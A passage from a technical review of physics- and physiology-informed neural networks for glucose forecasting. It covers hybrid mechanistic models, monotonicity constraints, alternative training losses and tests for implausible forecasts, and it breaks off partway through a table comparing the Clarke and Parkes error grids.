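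They also measured whether $L_f$ and $L_c$ pushed the network's weights in the same direction during training. In the two-term version, the median cosine similarity between the two gradients was −0.90 with basal records and −0.83 without, where −1 means exactly opposite. Some opposition is inevitable, because at a minimum of the combined loss the two gradients must cancel unless both are zero. The cosines show that training balanced the two terms, but not whether the equation or the records were closer to the truth. The researchers also kept the version of each network with the lowest validation error, so they chose the stopping point by accuracy alone.

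### How stable the coefficients are

A clinician might want to read $S_I$ as a patient's insulin sensitivity. To test whether the data support that reading, Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation separately to measured glucose and repeated the fit on 100 resamples of each person's recording days. They counted a coefficient as stable if its standard deviation across resamples was less than half its mean.

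Every fit met this standard for $G_b$ and $k_G$. For $S_I$ and $k_{\text{carb}}$, 72% of the fits with basal records and 83% of those without met it, probably because boluses and meals are much rarer than glucose readings and often coincide. In 47 of the 49 fits, the equation passed a local test of identifiability, meaning that small changes in the four coefficients had distinguishable effects on the forecasts, but passing did not guarantee a stable estimate.

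The coefficients that PMB-NN learned often disagreed with these separate fits. Depending on the coefficient and the period, only 28% to 62.5% of the learned values fell inside the 95% intervals from the resamples. People's rankings by $S_I$ had a correlation of only 0.38 between the two periods, compared with 0.68 for $G_b$. A change in $S_I$ from one month to the next is therefore weak evidence that a person's insulin sensitivity has changed.

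### A mechanistic core with learned parts

A neural differential equation uses a network to calculate how fast each state is changing, and a solver adds up those changes to produce a forecast. In 2024, Zou and colleagues arranged glucose models on a spectrum from purely mechanistic to purely learned. A simplified form of their hybrid is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = c_1\,m(s,x;\beta) + c_2\,f(s,x;\theta),$$

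where $s$ contains the states, $x$ the treatments, $m$ the known equations and $f$ a neural network. Setting $c_2$ to zero gives the mechanistic model. Setting both to one lets the network correct the equations. A more flexible version sets $c_1$ to zero but preserves the wiring, meaning which states and treatments can influence which others. Some versions also let the parameters $\beta$ change over time.

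A hybrid model that keeps only which variables affect which from a physiological equation can get the direction of an effect wrong. If the known equation is $ds/dt = -as + bx + c$ with positive $b$, a larger $x$ always raises $s$. After a neural network $f(s,x)$ replaces the right-hand side, $s$ still depends on $x$, but a larger $x$ may lower it. One trained hybrid predicted that eating carbohydrate would lower glucose.

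The data came from 94 exercise sessions by 32 people with type 1 diabetes. All were under 40 and used pumps that did not adjust insulin automatically. Each model received four hours of history and predicted glucose for the first 30 minutes of exercise. Hybrids were more accurate than either the mechanistic model or the purely learned ones. But more flexible hybrids were worse at identifying which of three treatment plans would give the highest average glucose. Most of the purely learned models did worse than guessing at this task, choosing the wrong plan more than two thirds of the time.

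Zou and colleagues therefore added a causal loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{causal}}.$$

The causal loss is calculated from three copies of a recorded session that differ in one input, for instance 0, 50 or 100 grams of added carbohydrate. Nobody knows what glucose would have been in each case, but 100 grams should give the highest average glucose. A softmax function converts the three predicted averages into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the copy that should have the highest average.

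Suppose the model predicts averages of 120, 130 and 140 mg/dL for the three amounts, and the softmax multiplies each by 0.1 before exponentiating. The 100-gram plan gets a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If the model reverses the order, the probability falls to 0.09 and the loss rises to 2.41. But if it predicts 130, 120 and 140, it wrongly predicts that 50 grams lowers glucose, and the loss is still 0.41 because the loss uses only the probability of the 100-gram plan. The researchers planned to extend the loss to the full ranking.

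With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the hybrids rarely chose the wrong plan and their predictive error stayed low. The causal loss is still a soft constraint, but it acts on altered inputs, so unlike PMB-NN's penalty, it directly constrains the response to treatment. However, the tests altered inputs in the same ways as the training, so they do not show whether the models would rank unfamiliar treatments correctly.

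Joint training creates another problem, because the learned part can take over and leave the equations with no influence. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, avoid this by freezing the mechanistic core before they train the corrections. They also separate the corrections for the effect of treatment from those for everything else:

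$$\frac{dX}{dt} = F_p + F_{np} + \left[F_p^{\eta} + F_{np}^{\eta}\right]\eta(t).$$

Here $\eta(t)$ is the treatment, the subscript $p$ marks the known equations and $np$ marks the learned corrections.

One of their two tests concerned the anesthetic propofol. They took the characteristics of 12,155 hospital patients from a database and simulated each patient's drug concentrations with a detailed model based on about 1,000 people. The hybrid's core was an older model based on only 24 adults. The training data excluded anyone over 60 or with a body mass index above 30. They then used each forecaster to choose the dose that would bring the concentration in the brain closest to a target.

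The purely learned model chose the most accurate doses for patients like those in the training data. The hybrid did best for patients who were over 60, had a body mass index above 30, or both. The mechanistic model was the least accurate except for patients who met both conditions, for whom the purely learned model was worse. In the other test, on a simulated pendulum, the hybrid again kept its accuracy better when the applied force was outside the training range.

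These results support a frozen core for unfamiliar patients, but the test was easier than forecasting from real glucose records. The method assumes that doses are set in advance rather than adjusted to the patient's changing state, which excludes the feedback that makes pump records misleading. The simulated data also came from another propofol model, so the core was probably closer to them than any equation is to a real patient. The core's response to a dose is fixed, but the learned correction $F_{np}^{\eta}$ can be negative, and if it is larger in magnitude than $F_p^{\eta}$, the combined response reverses.

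### Responses fixed by the architecture

De Carli, Licini and colleagues at the University of Bergamo provide the clearest comparison of soft and hard constraints in trained glucose models. In *Integrating Biological-Informed Recurrent Neural Networks for Glucose-Insulin Dynamics Modeling* (2025), they trained a recurrent network with a penalty for deviating from a simple physiological model. The network receives insulin and carbohydrate together and predicts the insulin and meal states as well as glucose.

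In *Knowledge-guided recurrent neural networks for glucose–insulin dynamics modeling* (2026), De Carli, Licini and colleagues kept the penalty but split the network into three compartments. The insulin compartment receives only insulin, the meal compartment receives only carbohydrate, and the glucose compartment combines their outputs. They tested both designs on ten virtual adults. In a plotted example, meals altered the undivided network's estimate of insulin on board, although that quantity should depend only on insulin. This cannot happen in the divided network, because no path leads from carbohydrate to the insulin compartment.

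The hard constraint did not reduce accuracy. The table gives average RMSEs in mg/dL for three of the eight network sizes.

| Hidden units | No physiology | Penalty only | Penalty and separate compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 18.1 |
| 48 | 22.1 | 19.6 | 16.3 |
| 96 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 18.4 |

The compartments also need about 40% fewer trainable parameters. However, the architecture does not prevent the glucose compartment from combining its inputs with the wrong sign. When De Carli and colleagues simulated boluses and meals, predicted glucose moved in the correct direction in all ten virtual adults.

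In *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025) built ten small networks, one for each state of a physiological model, with the same connections as the model's equations. After training, they used a solver to check whether each network responded to its inputs in the right direction. For each input, the solver searched for two sets of values that differed only in that input and made the network respond in the wrong direction. Two of the networks had no violation above a small tolerance. The others had violations the researchers considered negligible, such as 0.02 mg/dL for glucose. This check covers every input in the tested range, unlike a direction test, which covers only the cases someone tries.

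The guarantee does not cover the finished forecaster, because the researchers personalized the model by adding a second network that they did not verify. This network is trained on each person's own data and adjusts the rate of glucose change. It receives the insulin-action states, so it could weaken or reverse the verified response. Across 394 people, simulated time in the target range averaged 75.1%, compared with a measured 74.4%. This is evidence that the model produces realistic averages, but it does not show that the model responds correctly to a changed dose.

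A monotone network builds the direction into its structure. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof that such a network preserves the order of its inputs. If one input is larger than another, multiplying both by the same non-negative weight and adding the same constant never reverses their order. Applying an activation function that never decreases doesn't reverse it either, so the order holds through every layer. Developers can make the weights non-negative by squaring them, as *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) does to ensure that a patient's predicted cumulative risk never falls over time.

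A glucose forecast should rise with carbohydrate and fall with insulin, while past readings may raise or lower it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes how to set these rules for each input. The first layer has non-negative weights for carbohydrate, non-positive weights for insulin and unrestricted weights for past glucose, and all later weights are non-negative.

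The simplest monotone networks, however, are too rigid to fit a carbohydrate effect that levels off at large meals, because with common convex activation functions they can represent only convex functions. Bounded activation functions avoid this, but according to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), poor starting weights can then make the gradients vanish, which stalls training. Zou and colleagues rejected monotone networks as too restrictive for a hybrid. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) offers a soft alternative, a loss term that penalizes slopes with the wrong sign.

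Confounding is a more basic problem. In the pump example, the MSE falls steadily as the predicted effect of a unit of insulin moves from −10 to +20. If the architecture forbids positive values, the MSE is lowest at zero, so the forecaster predicts no response to insulin instead of a reversed one. It would still pass a direction test that accepts unchanged forecasts, such as the one in the PMB-NN study. The sign constraint prevents the most dangerous error, but the size of the effect has to come from better data or an independent estimate.

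In *Meta-Learning for Physically-Constrained Neural System Identification* (2025), a network calculates provisional states and outputs, and a final projection layer adjusts them to satisfy physical constraints. The Bergamo networks use a simple version that replaces any negative glucose, insulin or meal value with zero. Like the limits in a constrained filter, a projection layer restricts values but not responses to inputs, so the forecast can still be flat or respond in the wrong direction.

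### When the equations fit poorly

Building an equation into a forecaster also builds in the equation's errors. PMB-NN's equation uses a time constant of 120 minutes for every meal. If we ignore the return to the operating point, a fatty meal with a constant of, say, 240 minutes would have 12% of its total effect on glucose in the first half hour, but the equation gives 22%. A carbohydrate coefficient fitted to that half hour would be about half its correct size, so by four hours the equation would predict 46% of the meal's total effect instead of the actual 63%. The network could learn to correct this error from the records, but the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

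In *PhysioSeq2Seq*, Tran, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use a physiological model only as a source of inputs, which gives the network more freedom. They match each three-hour glucose history to the best-fitting of 300 versions of the Hovorka model and pass that version's ten states to a recurrent network. In 74 people left out of training, the mean absolute error at four hours was 39.3 mg/dL, compared with 67.9 for the matched physiological model alone. Tran and colleagues describe the states as a constraint that keeps long forecasts plausible. But a network can ignore or misuse its inputs, so supplying the states this way is weaker than even a soft constraint.

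Their inputs also contain fixed assumptions. The formula for insulin on board uses one absorption curve for everyone and leaves out doses from the last hour. Before each forecast, the researchers reset the physiological model's gut to empty, so the model's future states leave out any carbohydrate the person has just eaten.

A poorly fitting equation can still seem to improve a network. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, trained a classifier to recognize false alarms for a dangerous fast heart rhythm, using the 10 seconds of signals before each alarm. During training, the network also estimated six numbers for a cardiac model that treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir:

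$$C\,\frac{dP}{dt} = Q - \frac{P}{R_p}.$$

Here $P$ is the pressure in the reservoir, $Q$ the blood flow from the heart, $C$ the elasticity of the arteries and $R_p$ their resistance. The training loss included the squared difference between simulated and recorded arterial pressure, when a recording was available.

Adding the cardiac model raised the test score from 81.7 to 85.1 on a set of 5,037 alarms split between training and testing. The score counts a missed true alarm five times as heavily as a false one. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues credit the cardiac model with most of the improvement. But an ordinary network that reconstructed the signals without any cardiac equations scored 84.2. The difference of 0.9 is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.65 across five training runs. Most of the gain may therefore have come from the reconstruction task.

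The error in simulated pressure fell by only 2 to 3% during training, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the cardiac model. Timing is probably another cause, because the six numbers include the heart rate but not when the first beat starts, so the simulated pulses will usually be out of step with the recorded ones. Squared error then favors a nearly flat pressure curve, for the same reason that it flattens a mistimed glucose rhythm. The researchers remove the cardiac model before using the classifier, so it does not constrain the final decision about an alarm.

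## Fitting to more than squared error

When the timing of a rhythm is uncertain, squared error favors an average, even if the network includes physiological equations. Developers can instead change the objective to penalize flattened forecasts more. But each new term is also a proxy, and a model may do well on it without its forecasts becoming more physiologically plausible.

### Adding a distance between distributions

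A flat forecast of 140 mg/dL has the same average as glucose that swings between 110 and 170, but a very different distribution of values. A second term in the cost can penalize that difference:

$$\text{cost} = \text{MSE} + \lambda D.$$

Here $D$ is a distance between the forecast and observed distributions, and $\lambda$ is its weight. A convenient choice for $D$ is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest mean squared distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two rhythms centered on 140 with swings of $a$ and 30, this distance is $(30-a)^2/2$. The flat line has a distance of 450, and any rhythm with the full swing of 30 has a distance of zero, whatever its timing.

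The flat line therefore has a loss of $450 + 450\lambda$. A full rhythm with a phase error of $\delta$ still has a loss of $900(1-\cos\delta)$, which is lower than the flat line's when $\lambda$ is greater than $1 - 2\cos\delta$.

| Timing error of the full rhythm | Its MSE | Weight above which it beats the flat line |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 450 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 900 | 1 |
| 40 minutes | 1,350 | 2 |
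| 60 minutes | 1,800 | 3 |

If a forecast can have any swing, the best one lies between the swing that minimizes MSE and the realistic swing. When the timing is completely unknown, the best swing is $30\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A weight of $\lambda = 1$ gives a swing of 15 mg/dL and raises the MSE from 450 to 563, while a weight of 9 gives 27 mg/dL and raises it to 815. Making the swing more realistic raises the MSE much less when the timing is roughly known. With a timing standard deviation of 20 minutes, a weight of 1 increases the best swing from 17.3 to 23.7 mg/dL and the MSE from 300 to 320.

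The distribution term ignores the order of the values. A rhythm with a period of five hours, or five days, has the same long-run distribution as one with a period of two hours, so $D$ is zero for all of them. When readings are sparse, $D$ can also be zero for a curve with the wrong amplitude. In the earlier example of hourly readings that alternate between 155 and 125 mg/dL, the damped curve has half the patient's real swing but passes through every reading, so it matches both the readings and their distribution perfectly.

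### Data assimilation with several cost functions

In their November 2024 follow-up to the intensive-care study, Albers and colleagues developed an objective function of this kind for estimating a model's starting states and parameters. Fitting the first day more closely had removed patient 593's oscillations and moved patient 426's parameters to the boundary between steady and oscillating behavior. There, some copies of the model oscillated and others settled to a steady level, which gave the filter a varied set of curves for matching the data's mean and variance.

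The new method maximizes a weighted sum of terms, each of which measures a different kind of agreement.

| Term | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| $L_1$ | Each glucose estimate and the reading at that time |
| $L_2$ | The distributions of estimates and readings, which may change slowly |
| $L_3$ | Each glucose estimate and the model's prediction from the previous time |
| $L_4$ | Each estimate of an unmeasured variable and the model's prediction of it |
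| $L_5$ onward | Each parameter and its own earlier value |

$L_1$ limits the influence of any single outlying reading. $L_2$ is based on the squared difference between two smoothed distributions, which is zero only if they are the same. The last terms let parameters drift, so the model can adapt to a changing patient or a wrongly recorded time without losing its rhythm. The researchers set the weights by hand.

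They also replaced the ultradian model with a generic oscillator. Glucose moves around a local average $b$ with a swing of $r$, and the unmeasured variable stands for insulin and related processes. Over an interval $\Delta t$, the phase advances at a steady rate and the swing moves toward a baseline amplitude $a$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \left(1-e^{-\Delta t/T}\right)a + e^{-\Delta t/T}\,r.$$

The researchers set $T$ to one average period. If $a$ is 30 mg/dL and the current estimate is flat, the predicted swing grows to 19 mg/dL after one period without a reading. If $a$ is zero and the current swing is 30 mg/dL, the swing shrinks to 11 mg/dL over the same time. The user's choice of baseline therefore determines much of what the model predicts between sparse readings.

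For the intensive-care test, Albers and colleagues fitted the ultradian model to a week of patient 593's records and used the average parameters to simulate glucose every minute. They then sampled the simulation on three schedules: at the times staff had actually taken readings, at random intervals of 60 to 90 minutes, and every five minutes. With the oscillating baseline, the method reproduced the average and the size of the swings on all three. Only the five-minute readings let it recover the right frequency and correctly reproduce the pause in the simulated rhythm during a short interruption in feeding.

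The other test used real data from a healthy person in ordinary life, with 120 finger-stick readings and 7,722 sensor readings over about a month. This person's glucose rose after meals and then settled. On both sparse schedules, estimates of glucose at individual times and of its distribution were better when the researchers assumed no lasting oscillation. With five-minute readings, the choice made no appreciable difference. Assuming an oscillation that a patient does not have can therefore increase the error, and sparse readings may be too few to correct it. The parameters also varied much more when the researchers wrongly assumed an oscillation, which may be a warning sign.

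Albers and colleagues judged the results by eye and reported no error scores. They tested how well the method reconstructs glucose within a recorded period and left its use on intensive-care patients to future work. In the simulated test, the sparse fits oscillated partly because the researchers had set the model to oscillate, so a rhythm in such a fit is weak evidence that the patient has one.

### Matching long-run behavior and transitions

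A dynamical system's invariant measure is the long-run distribution of the states it visits. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published a way to train a neural network to match it. They group the observed states into cells, with more cells where the data are dense, and estimate the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell in one time step. These probabilities form a transition matrix, which also determines the long-run share of time the system spends in each cell. A state near a boundary counts partly toward several cells, so the matrix changes smoothly with the model and ordinary gradient training works.

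Suppose a sensor reads the two-hour glucose rhythm every 30 minutes, at its lows, midpoints and highs. The transition matrix is then as follows.

| Glucose now (mg/dL) | Next reading 110 | Next reading 140 | Next reading 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 140 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 170 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The long-run shares are 25% at 110, 50% at 140 and 25% at 170. A forecast that stays at 110 for six hours, 140 for twelve and 170 for six has the same shares, so matching the invariant measure would not rule it out. Matching the whole matrix would rule it out, because this forecast usually stays at the same value between readings.

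Huang and colleagues tested both objectives on two standard chaotic systems, not on patient data. Lorenz-63 is a three-variable model of convection, and Lorenz-96 is a ring of interacting variables, here five, that researchers use to test weather-forecasting methods. The training data were noisy and widely spaced in time. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to minimize next-step squared error. In the table below, RMSE is the error one step ahead, and the Wasserstein distance compares the long-run distributions. Both are measured against clean data and averaged over ten training runs.

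| Training objective and system | RMSE, new objective | RMSE, pointwise fitting | Wasserstein, new objective | Wasserstein, pointwise fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant measure, Lorenz-63 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 9.59 | 12.29 |
| Invariant measure, Lorenz-96 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.49 | 3.02 |
| Transition matrix, Lorenz-63 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 5.38 | 19.65 |
| Transition matrix, Lorenz-96 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 2.78 | 6.53 |

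The new objectives did better on both measures, even though pointwise fitting minimizes next-step error directly. The pointwise networks probably did worse because they also fitted the noise. In several runs, their simulated trajectories became stuck near a fixed point or in a false repeating orbit, which resembles the flattened glucose rhythm. The stopping rule may have contributed. Training ended when each loss had fallen to a set percentage of its starting value, which in one test on Lorenz-63 took 26,000 iterations for pointwise fitting and 2,500 for the invariant measure. Stopping the pointwise networks when their error on separate data was lowest might have narrowed the gap.

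The researchers also tested the two objectives on tasks of different difficulty. Many different systems share the same invariant measure, so in the invariant-measure tests they supplied most of the equations and the network learned only the missing part. In the transition-matrix tests, the network learned all the equations. Neither objective had known equations in the forecasts of real sea-surface temperatures, where the one-step RMSE was 118 for the invariant measure and 26 for the transition matrix.

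A transition matrix can also omit whether a variable is rising or falling. In the glucose example, a forecaster could toss a coin at each 140 to decide whether glucose goes up or down next. Its forecasts would match the matrix exactly, but half of its highs would be followed by another high only an hour later. The matrix cannot rule this out because a rising 140 and a falling 140 are in the same cell. Including insulin in the state would separate them, but hospitals do not measure it. The Lorenz tests used at least 500 pairs of observations covering every variable, while intensive-care staff measure glucose at most about once an hour.

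### Weighting errors by clinical danger

A forecast error of 30 mg/dL matters more when glucose is 60 mg/dL than when it is 140. *A Glucose-Specific Metric to Assess Predictors and Identify Models* (Del Favero, Facchinetti and Cobelli, 2012) therefore proposes gMSE, which multiplies squared error by a penalty based on an error grid, a chart that classifies glucose errors by their clinical consequences. The penalty adds weight when a forecast is too high during low glucose or too low during high glucose. In the paper's comparison of two real forecasts, the one with more clinical risk had the lower MSE but the higher gMSE.

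Weighting moves the average but does not remove it. Take the earlier person who has taken a mealtime bolus and may or may not have eaten, so that glucose will be either 60 or 180 mg/dL with equal probability. If squared errors at 60 count $w$ times as much, the best forecast is

$$f = \frac{180+60w}{1+w}.$$

A weight of 3 lowers the forecast from 120 to 90, which also will not occur. The forecast falls below 70 and sets off an alarm only if the weight exceeds 11.

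Glimmer, the loss that Namazi and Shakeri tested on one of their forecasters, uses absolute errors instead. Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues (2025), in *Glycemic-Aware and Architecture-Agnostic Training Framework for Blood Glucose Forecasting*, define it as

$$L = w_{\text{low}}\,A_{\text{low}} + A_{\text{target}} + w_{\text{high}}\,A_{\text{high}},$$

where each $A$ is the mean absolute error for readings below 70, from 70 to 180, or above 180 mg/dL. For 60-minute forecasts on OhioT1DM, their training framework reduced the RMSE of one network from 32.0 to 24.0 mg/dL, and that of a transformer from 30.1 to 28.0. Averaged over OhioT1DM and a new dataset of 25 people, the first network's recall of low and high glucose rose from 83% to 98%, and its precision from 60% to 78%.

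The loss alone may not explain these gains. With the same inputs, no choice of loss can bring the expected squared error below that of the conditional mean, so a 25% drop in RMSE suggests that the original network was far from that limit. The framework also includes two constructed inputs, a long moving average of glucose and a label for the current glucose range, which may have helped.

An automated search chose each person's weights by minimizing RMSE on validation data, so the weights don't really measure danger either. Khamesian and colleagues list this method of choosing weights as a limitation. For the first network, the weight on low glucose ranged from 1.00 to 5.69 across the 12 people in OhioT1DM, and for three of them it was smaller than the weight on high glucose.

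Other studies found the expected trade-off. *FedGlu* (2024) reports that a weighted loss reduced RMSE during low glucose by 52% compared with an MSE loss, but slightly increased overall RMSE. The weighted loss also produced more errors of the kind that lead to unnecessary treatment.

Namazi and Shakeri provide the best isolated test of Glimmer, having trained the PatchMLP network with and without it. With Glimmer, the 60-minute RMSE was lower in two of the four clinical trials and higher in the other two. The share of low-glucose episodes with at least 15 minutes' warning rose in all four, at nearly the same rate of false alarms. It rose from 39% to 48% in the trial of children aged 2 to 5 and by less than 3 percentage points in the others. The loss therefore seems to help with warnings, although it left the reversed response to basal insulin almost unchanged.

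It also doesn't help preserve the two-hour rhythm between 110 and 170 mg/dL. Every reading is in the target range, so every error has the same weight. Under absolute error, the flat line still has a lower error than a forecast that reproduces the rhythm but is off by more than 20 minutes.

Adding a penalty for squared error in the predicted change between successive forecasts cannot restore a rhythm by itself. The changes in a mistimed wave form another wave with the same timing error, so the threshold stays at 20 minutes. More generally, the average of all possible changes equals the change in the average, so the conditional mean still has the lowest expected loss. *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models* (De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi, 2020) added this penalty to the usual squared error and weighted both by clinical danger. In tests on six people with type 1 diabetes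 and six with type 2, the combination made forecasts more clinically acceptable, especially during low glucose, but reduced average accuracy.

A forecaster can reduce a danger-weighted loss by predicting danger more often. Suppose glucose will be either low or normal, and absolute errors count three times as much when it is low. The best forecast is the low value whenever its probability exceeds 25%. At a weight of 9, the threshold falls to 10%. Recall improves without any new information about the patient, and raising the glucose level that triggers an alarm in an ordinary forecaster could have much the same effect.

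### Scoring probability forecasts

A forecaster can also predict a probability distribution, which avoids having to choose a single curve. A scoring rule compares that distribution with what happened. The rule is proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which two of the weather networks mentioned earlier were trained on, is

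$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|.$$

Here $y$ is the measurement, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. The first term penalizes distance from the measurement, and the second rewards spread, so understating the uncertainty does not improve the expected score.

If the phase of the two-hour rhythm is completely unknown, a flat forecast of 140 has an expected CRPS of 19.1 mg/dL. Forecasting the true distribution of values between 110 and 170 lowers this to 12.2, so the flat forecast no longer has the best score.

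However, developers often score each time separately and average the results, which doesn't measure how the values at different times fit together. Suppose the center of the rhythm is lowered to 95 mg/dL, so that glucose falls to 65 in every cycle, and three sets of trajectories are simulated with readings every five minutes. The first set contains full waves with random timing, like the patient's. The second draws a new value from the same distribution at every reading. The third contains only flat lines, spread over the levels between 65 and 125 in the same proportions as the values in the waves.

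| Simulated trajectories | CRPS at each time | Chance of a reading below 70 within two hours | Chance of three such readings in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full waves, random timing | 12.2 | 100% | 98% |
| New draw at every reading | 12.2 | 99% | 11% |
| Flat lines at different levels | 12.2 | 19% | 19% |

All three have a perfect score at every time point, but only the waves look like a patient's glucose. A clinician using the flat lines would conclude that low glucose is unlikely, even though it is certain. The weather networks trained on CRPS kept their fine detail, so training on such a score can preserve detail in practice but does not guarantee it.

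Scoring the whole trajectory closes this gap. The energy score uses the same formula as the CRPS, but replaces each absolute difference with the distance between two complete trajectories, and it is strictly proper for their joint distribution. With two readings an hour apart, when a real wave has moved to the opposite side of its average, the expected energy score is 17.2 for the waves and 23.5 for the flat lines. The score still covers only the reading times. If those are hours apart, trajectories can have the best possible score and still behave unrealistically in between.

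Even a perfect score on whole trajectories does not guarantee that a model predicts the right response to treatment, because the forecast with the best expected score reproduces the treatment confounding in the records. In the earlier pump example, each extra unit of insulin accompanied a 20 mg/dL rise in glucose, so a probabilistic forecaster would score best by predicting that rise with complete confidence.

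## Tests that expose implausible forecasts

No training objective described so far rules out all four kinds of implausibility, so developers have to test for each kind separately. Most of these tests need only the forecasts and ordinary glucose readings. The response to treatment is harder to test because records never show what would have happened under a different dose.

### Values and hidden states

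The simplest test counts how often a value leaves its permitted range. For $n$ values $x_i$ with limits $L$ and $U$, the share outside is

$$V = \frac{\text{number of } x_i \text{ below } L \text{ or above } U}{n}.$$

Tests should check every copy of the model at every time step, because individual copies can break physiological limits while their average stays within them, and violations can occur between readings.

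At steps where a method enforces a limit, $V$ is zero by construction and therefore uninformative. The share of estimates exactly at the limit is more useful there, because the limit may be determining those estimates more than the readings are.

Without insulin measurements, glucose readings cannot confirm an insulin estimate, but they can help expose a bad one. A modeler can run the filter from several starting values. If the glucose forecasts agree but the insulin estimates remain far apart, the data have not determined insulin. The modeler can also measure the error directly in simulated patients, whose insulin is known, but only for patients who obey the simulator's equations. Measuring insulin in even a few blood samples from real patients would provide better evidence.

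### Size, speed and timing of the swings

The variance ratio detects a flattened forecast:

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{forecast})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{measured})}.$$

The ratio of a forecast's variance to the variance of the readings is 0 for a flat line and near 1 for a realistic trajectory. The test suits individual trajectories, such as one member of an ensemble. A forecast that averages over possible trajectories should have a ratio below 1, because it leaves out variation that the available information cannot predict. Measurement error also lowers the ratio, because it adds variance to the readings. If a rhythm has a variance of 450 (mg/dL)² and the meter's error has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, the readings have a variance of 550 (mg/dL)², and even a trajectory that matches the rhythm perfectly has a ratio of 450/550, or 0.82.

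Slow changes can hide a missing rhythm. In the earlier example of a patient whose level drifts with a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, the drift has a variance of 1,600 and the two-hour rhythm adds 450. A forecast that follows only the drift has a ratio of 1,600/2,050, or 0.78, which might look acceptable. Comparing the power at each frequency $f$ exposes the problem:

$$S(f) = \frac1n\left|\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k-\bar x)\,e^{-2\pi i f k\Delta t}\right|^2, \qquad R(f) = \frac{S_{\text{forecast}}(f)}{S_{\text{measured}}(f)}.$$

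Here $\Delta t$ is the time between readings. For the drifting patient, $R(f)$ is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at one cycle every two hours.

This comparison needs evenly spaced readings, more than two per cycle, over several cycles. A day of five-minute sensor readings covers 12 cycles of the two-hour rhythm, with 24 readings in each. Eight hospital readings a day are too few, even with statistical methods that allow uneven spacing. To test for the rhythm in intensive care, researchers would have to monitor at least some patients continuously for a day or two.

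A third test compares the long-run distributions of forecast and measured values. With equal numbers of each, one sorts both lists and compares them in order:

$$W = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\right)^2}.$$

This is the Wasserstein distance used earlier as a training objective. It is rarely zero, even for a perfect model, because every record is finite. The distance between two halves of the patient's own record is a reasonable baseline.

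None of these tests measures timing. *Dilated Recurrent Neural Networks for Glucose Forecasting in Type 1 Diabetes* calculates a time lag by sliding the forecast along the measured curve and finding the shift at which the two match best:

$$\tau_{\text{lag}} = \arg\max_k \sum_t \hat y(t+k)\,y(t).$$

If a rhythm repeats exactly every two hours, this formula gives the same result for a forecast 90 minutes late as for one 30 minutes early. Irregular events such as meals remove the ambiguity.

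### Response to treatment

In a direction test, the developer runs the forecaster twice on the same history and changes only the dose. The predicted effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{pred}} = \hat g_{\text{changed dose}} - \hat g_{\text{original dose}}.$$

If the changed plan adds insulin, $\Delta_{\text{pred}}$ should be negative. The test needs no insulin measurements and no record of the true response, because the expected sign is known in advance.

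A forecaster that ignores insulin always has an effect of zero, so the treatment of zeros matters. The test by Zhang and colleagues accepts an unchanged forecast, and for that reason they also calculated the size of the response. Namazi and Shakeri treat the direction of a null response as undefined, "not correct". A stricter test would require both the right sign and a minimum size, using the response ratio

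$$r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{pred}}}{\Delta_{\text{true}}}.$$

A simulator provides $\Delta_{\text{true}}$. For a real person, a rough substitute is the correction factor in their pump settings, which is the total fall in glucose they expect from one unit of insulin. If the correction factor is 40 mg/dL and the forecaster predicts that an extra unit will lower glucose by only 2 mg/dL after four hours, its response is almost certainly too weak. The timing of the check also matters because added insulin barely changed simulated glucose in the first half hour.

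Dosing software also has to put several plans in the right order. Kendall's tau compares every pair of plans. If $C$ pairs are in the right order and $D$ are in the wrong order, with no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

The six forecasters that reversed the effect of basal insulin in Namazi and Shakeri's simulations had values between −0.72 and −0.84. If there are no ties, a value of −0.8 means that 90% of the pairs are in the wrong order.

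To measure the true size of the response in real patients, researchers would need to vary treatment deliberately, for example by choosing at random between two doses that a clinician considers equally safe.

### Error grids

Two glucose forecasts that are each off by 40 mg/dL have the same squared error, 1,600, but can differ in their clinical consequences. If a person's glucose is 60 mg/dL and the forecast was 100, they need carbohydrate, but the forecast would not show this. If another person's glucose is 240 and the forecast was 200, both values are high and the treatment would be much the same.

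*Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose* (1987) introduced the Clarke error grid to capture this difference for home glucose meters. The grid plots each reported value against a reference value and assigns each pair a zone from A to E. The later Parkes grid has five zones with different boundaries. Researchers now apply both grids to forecasts, using the glucose value measured at the forecast time as the reference.

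| Zone | Clarke grid | Parkes grid |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within 20% of the reference, or both values low | No effect on treatment |
| B | Larger error, but no inappropriate treatment | Changes treatment, with little or no effect on the outcome |
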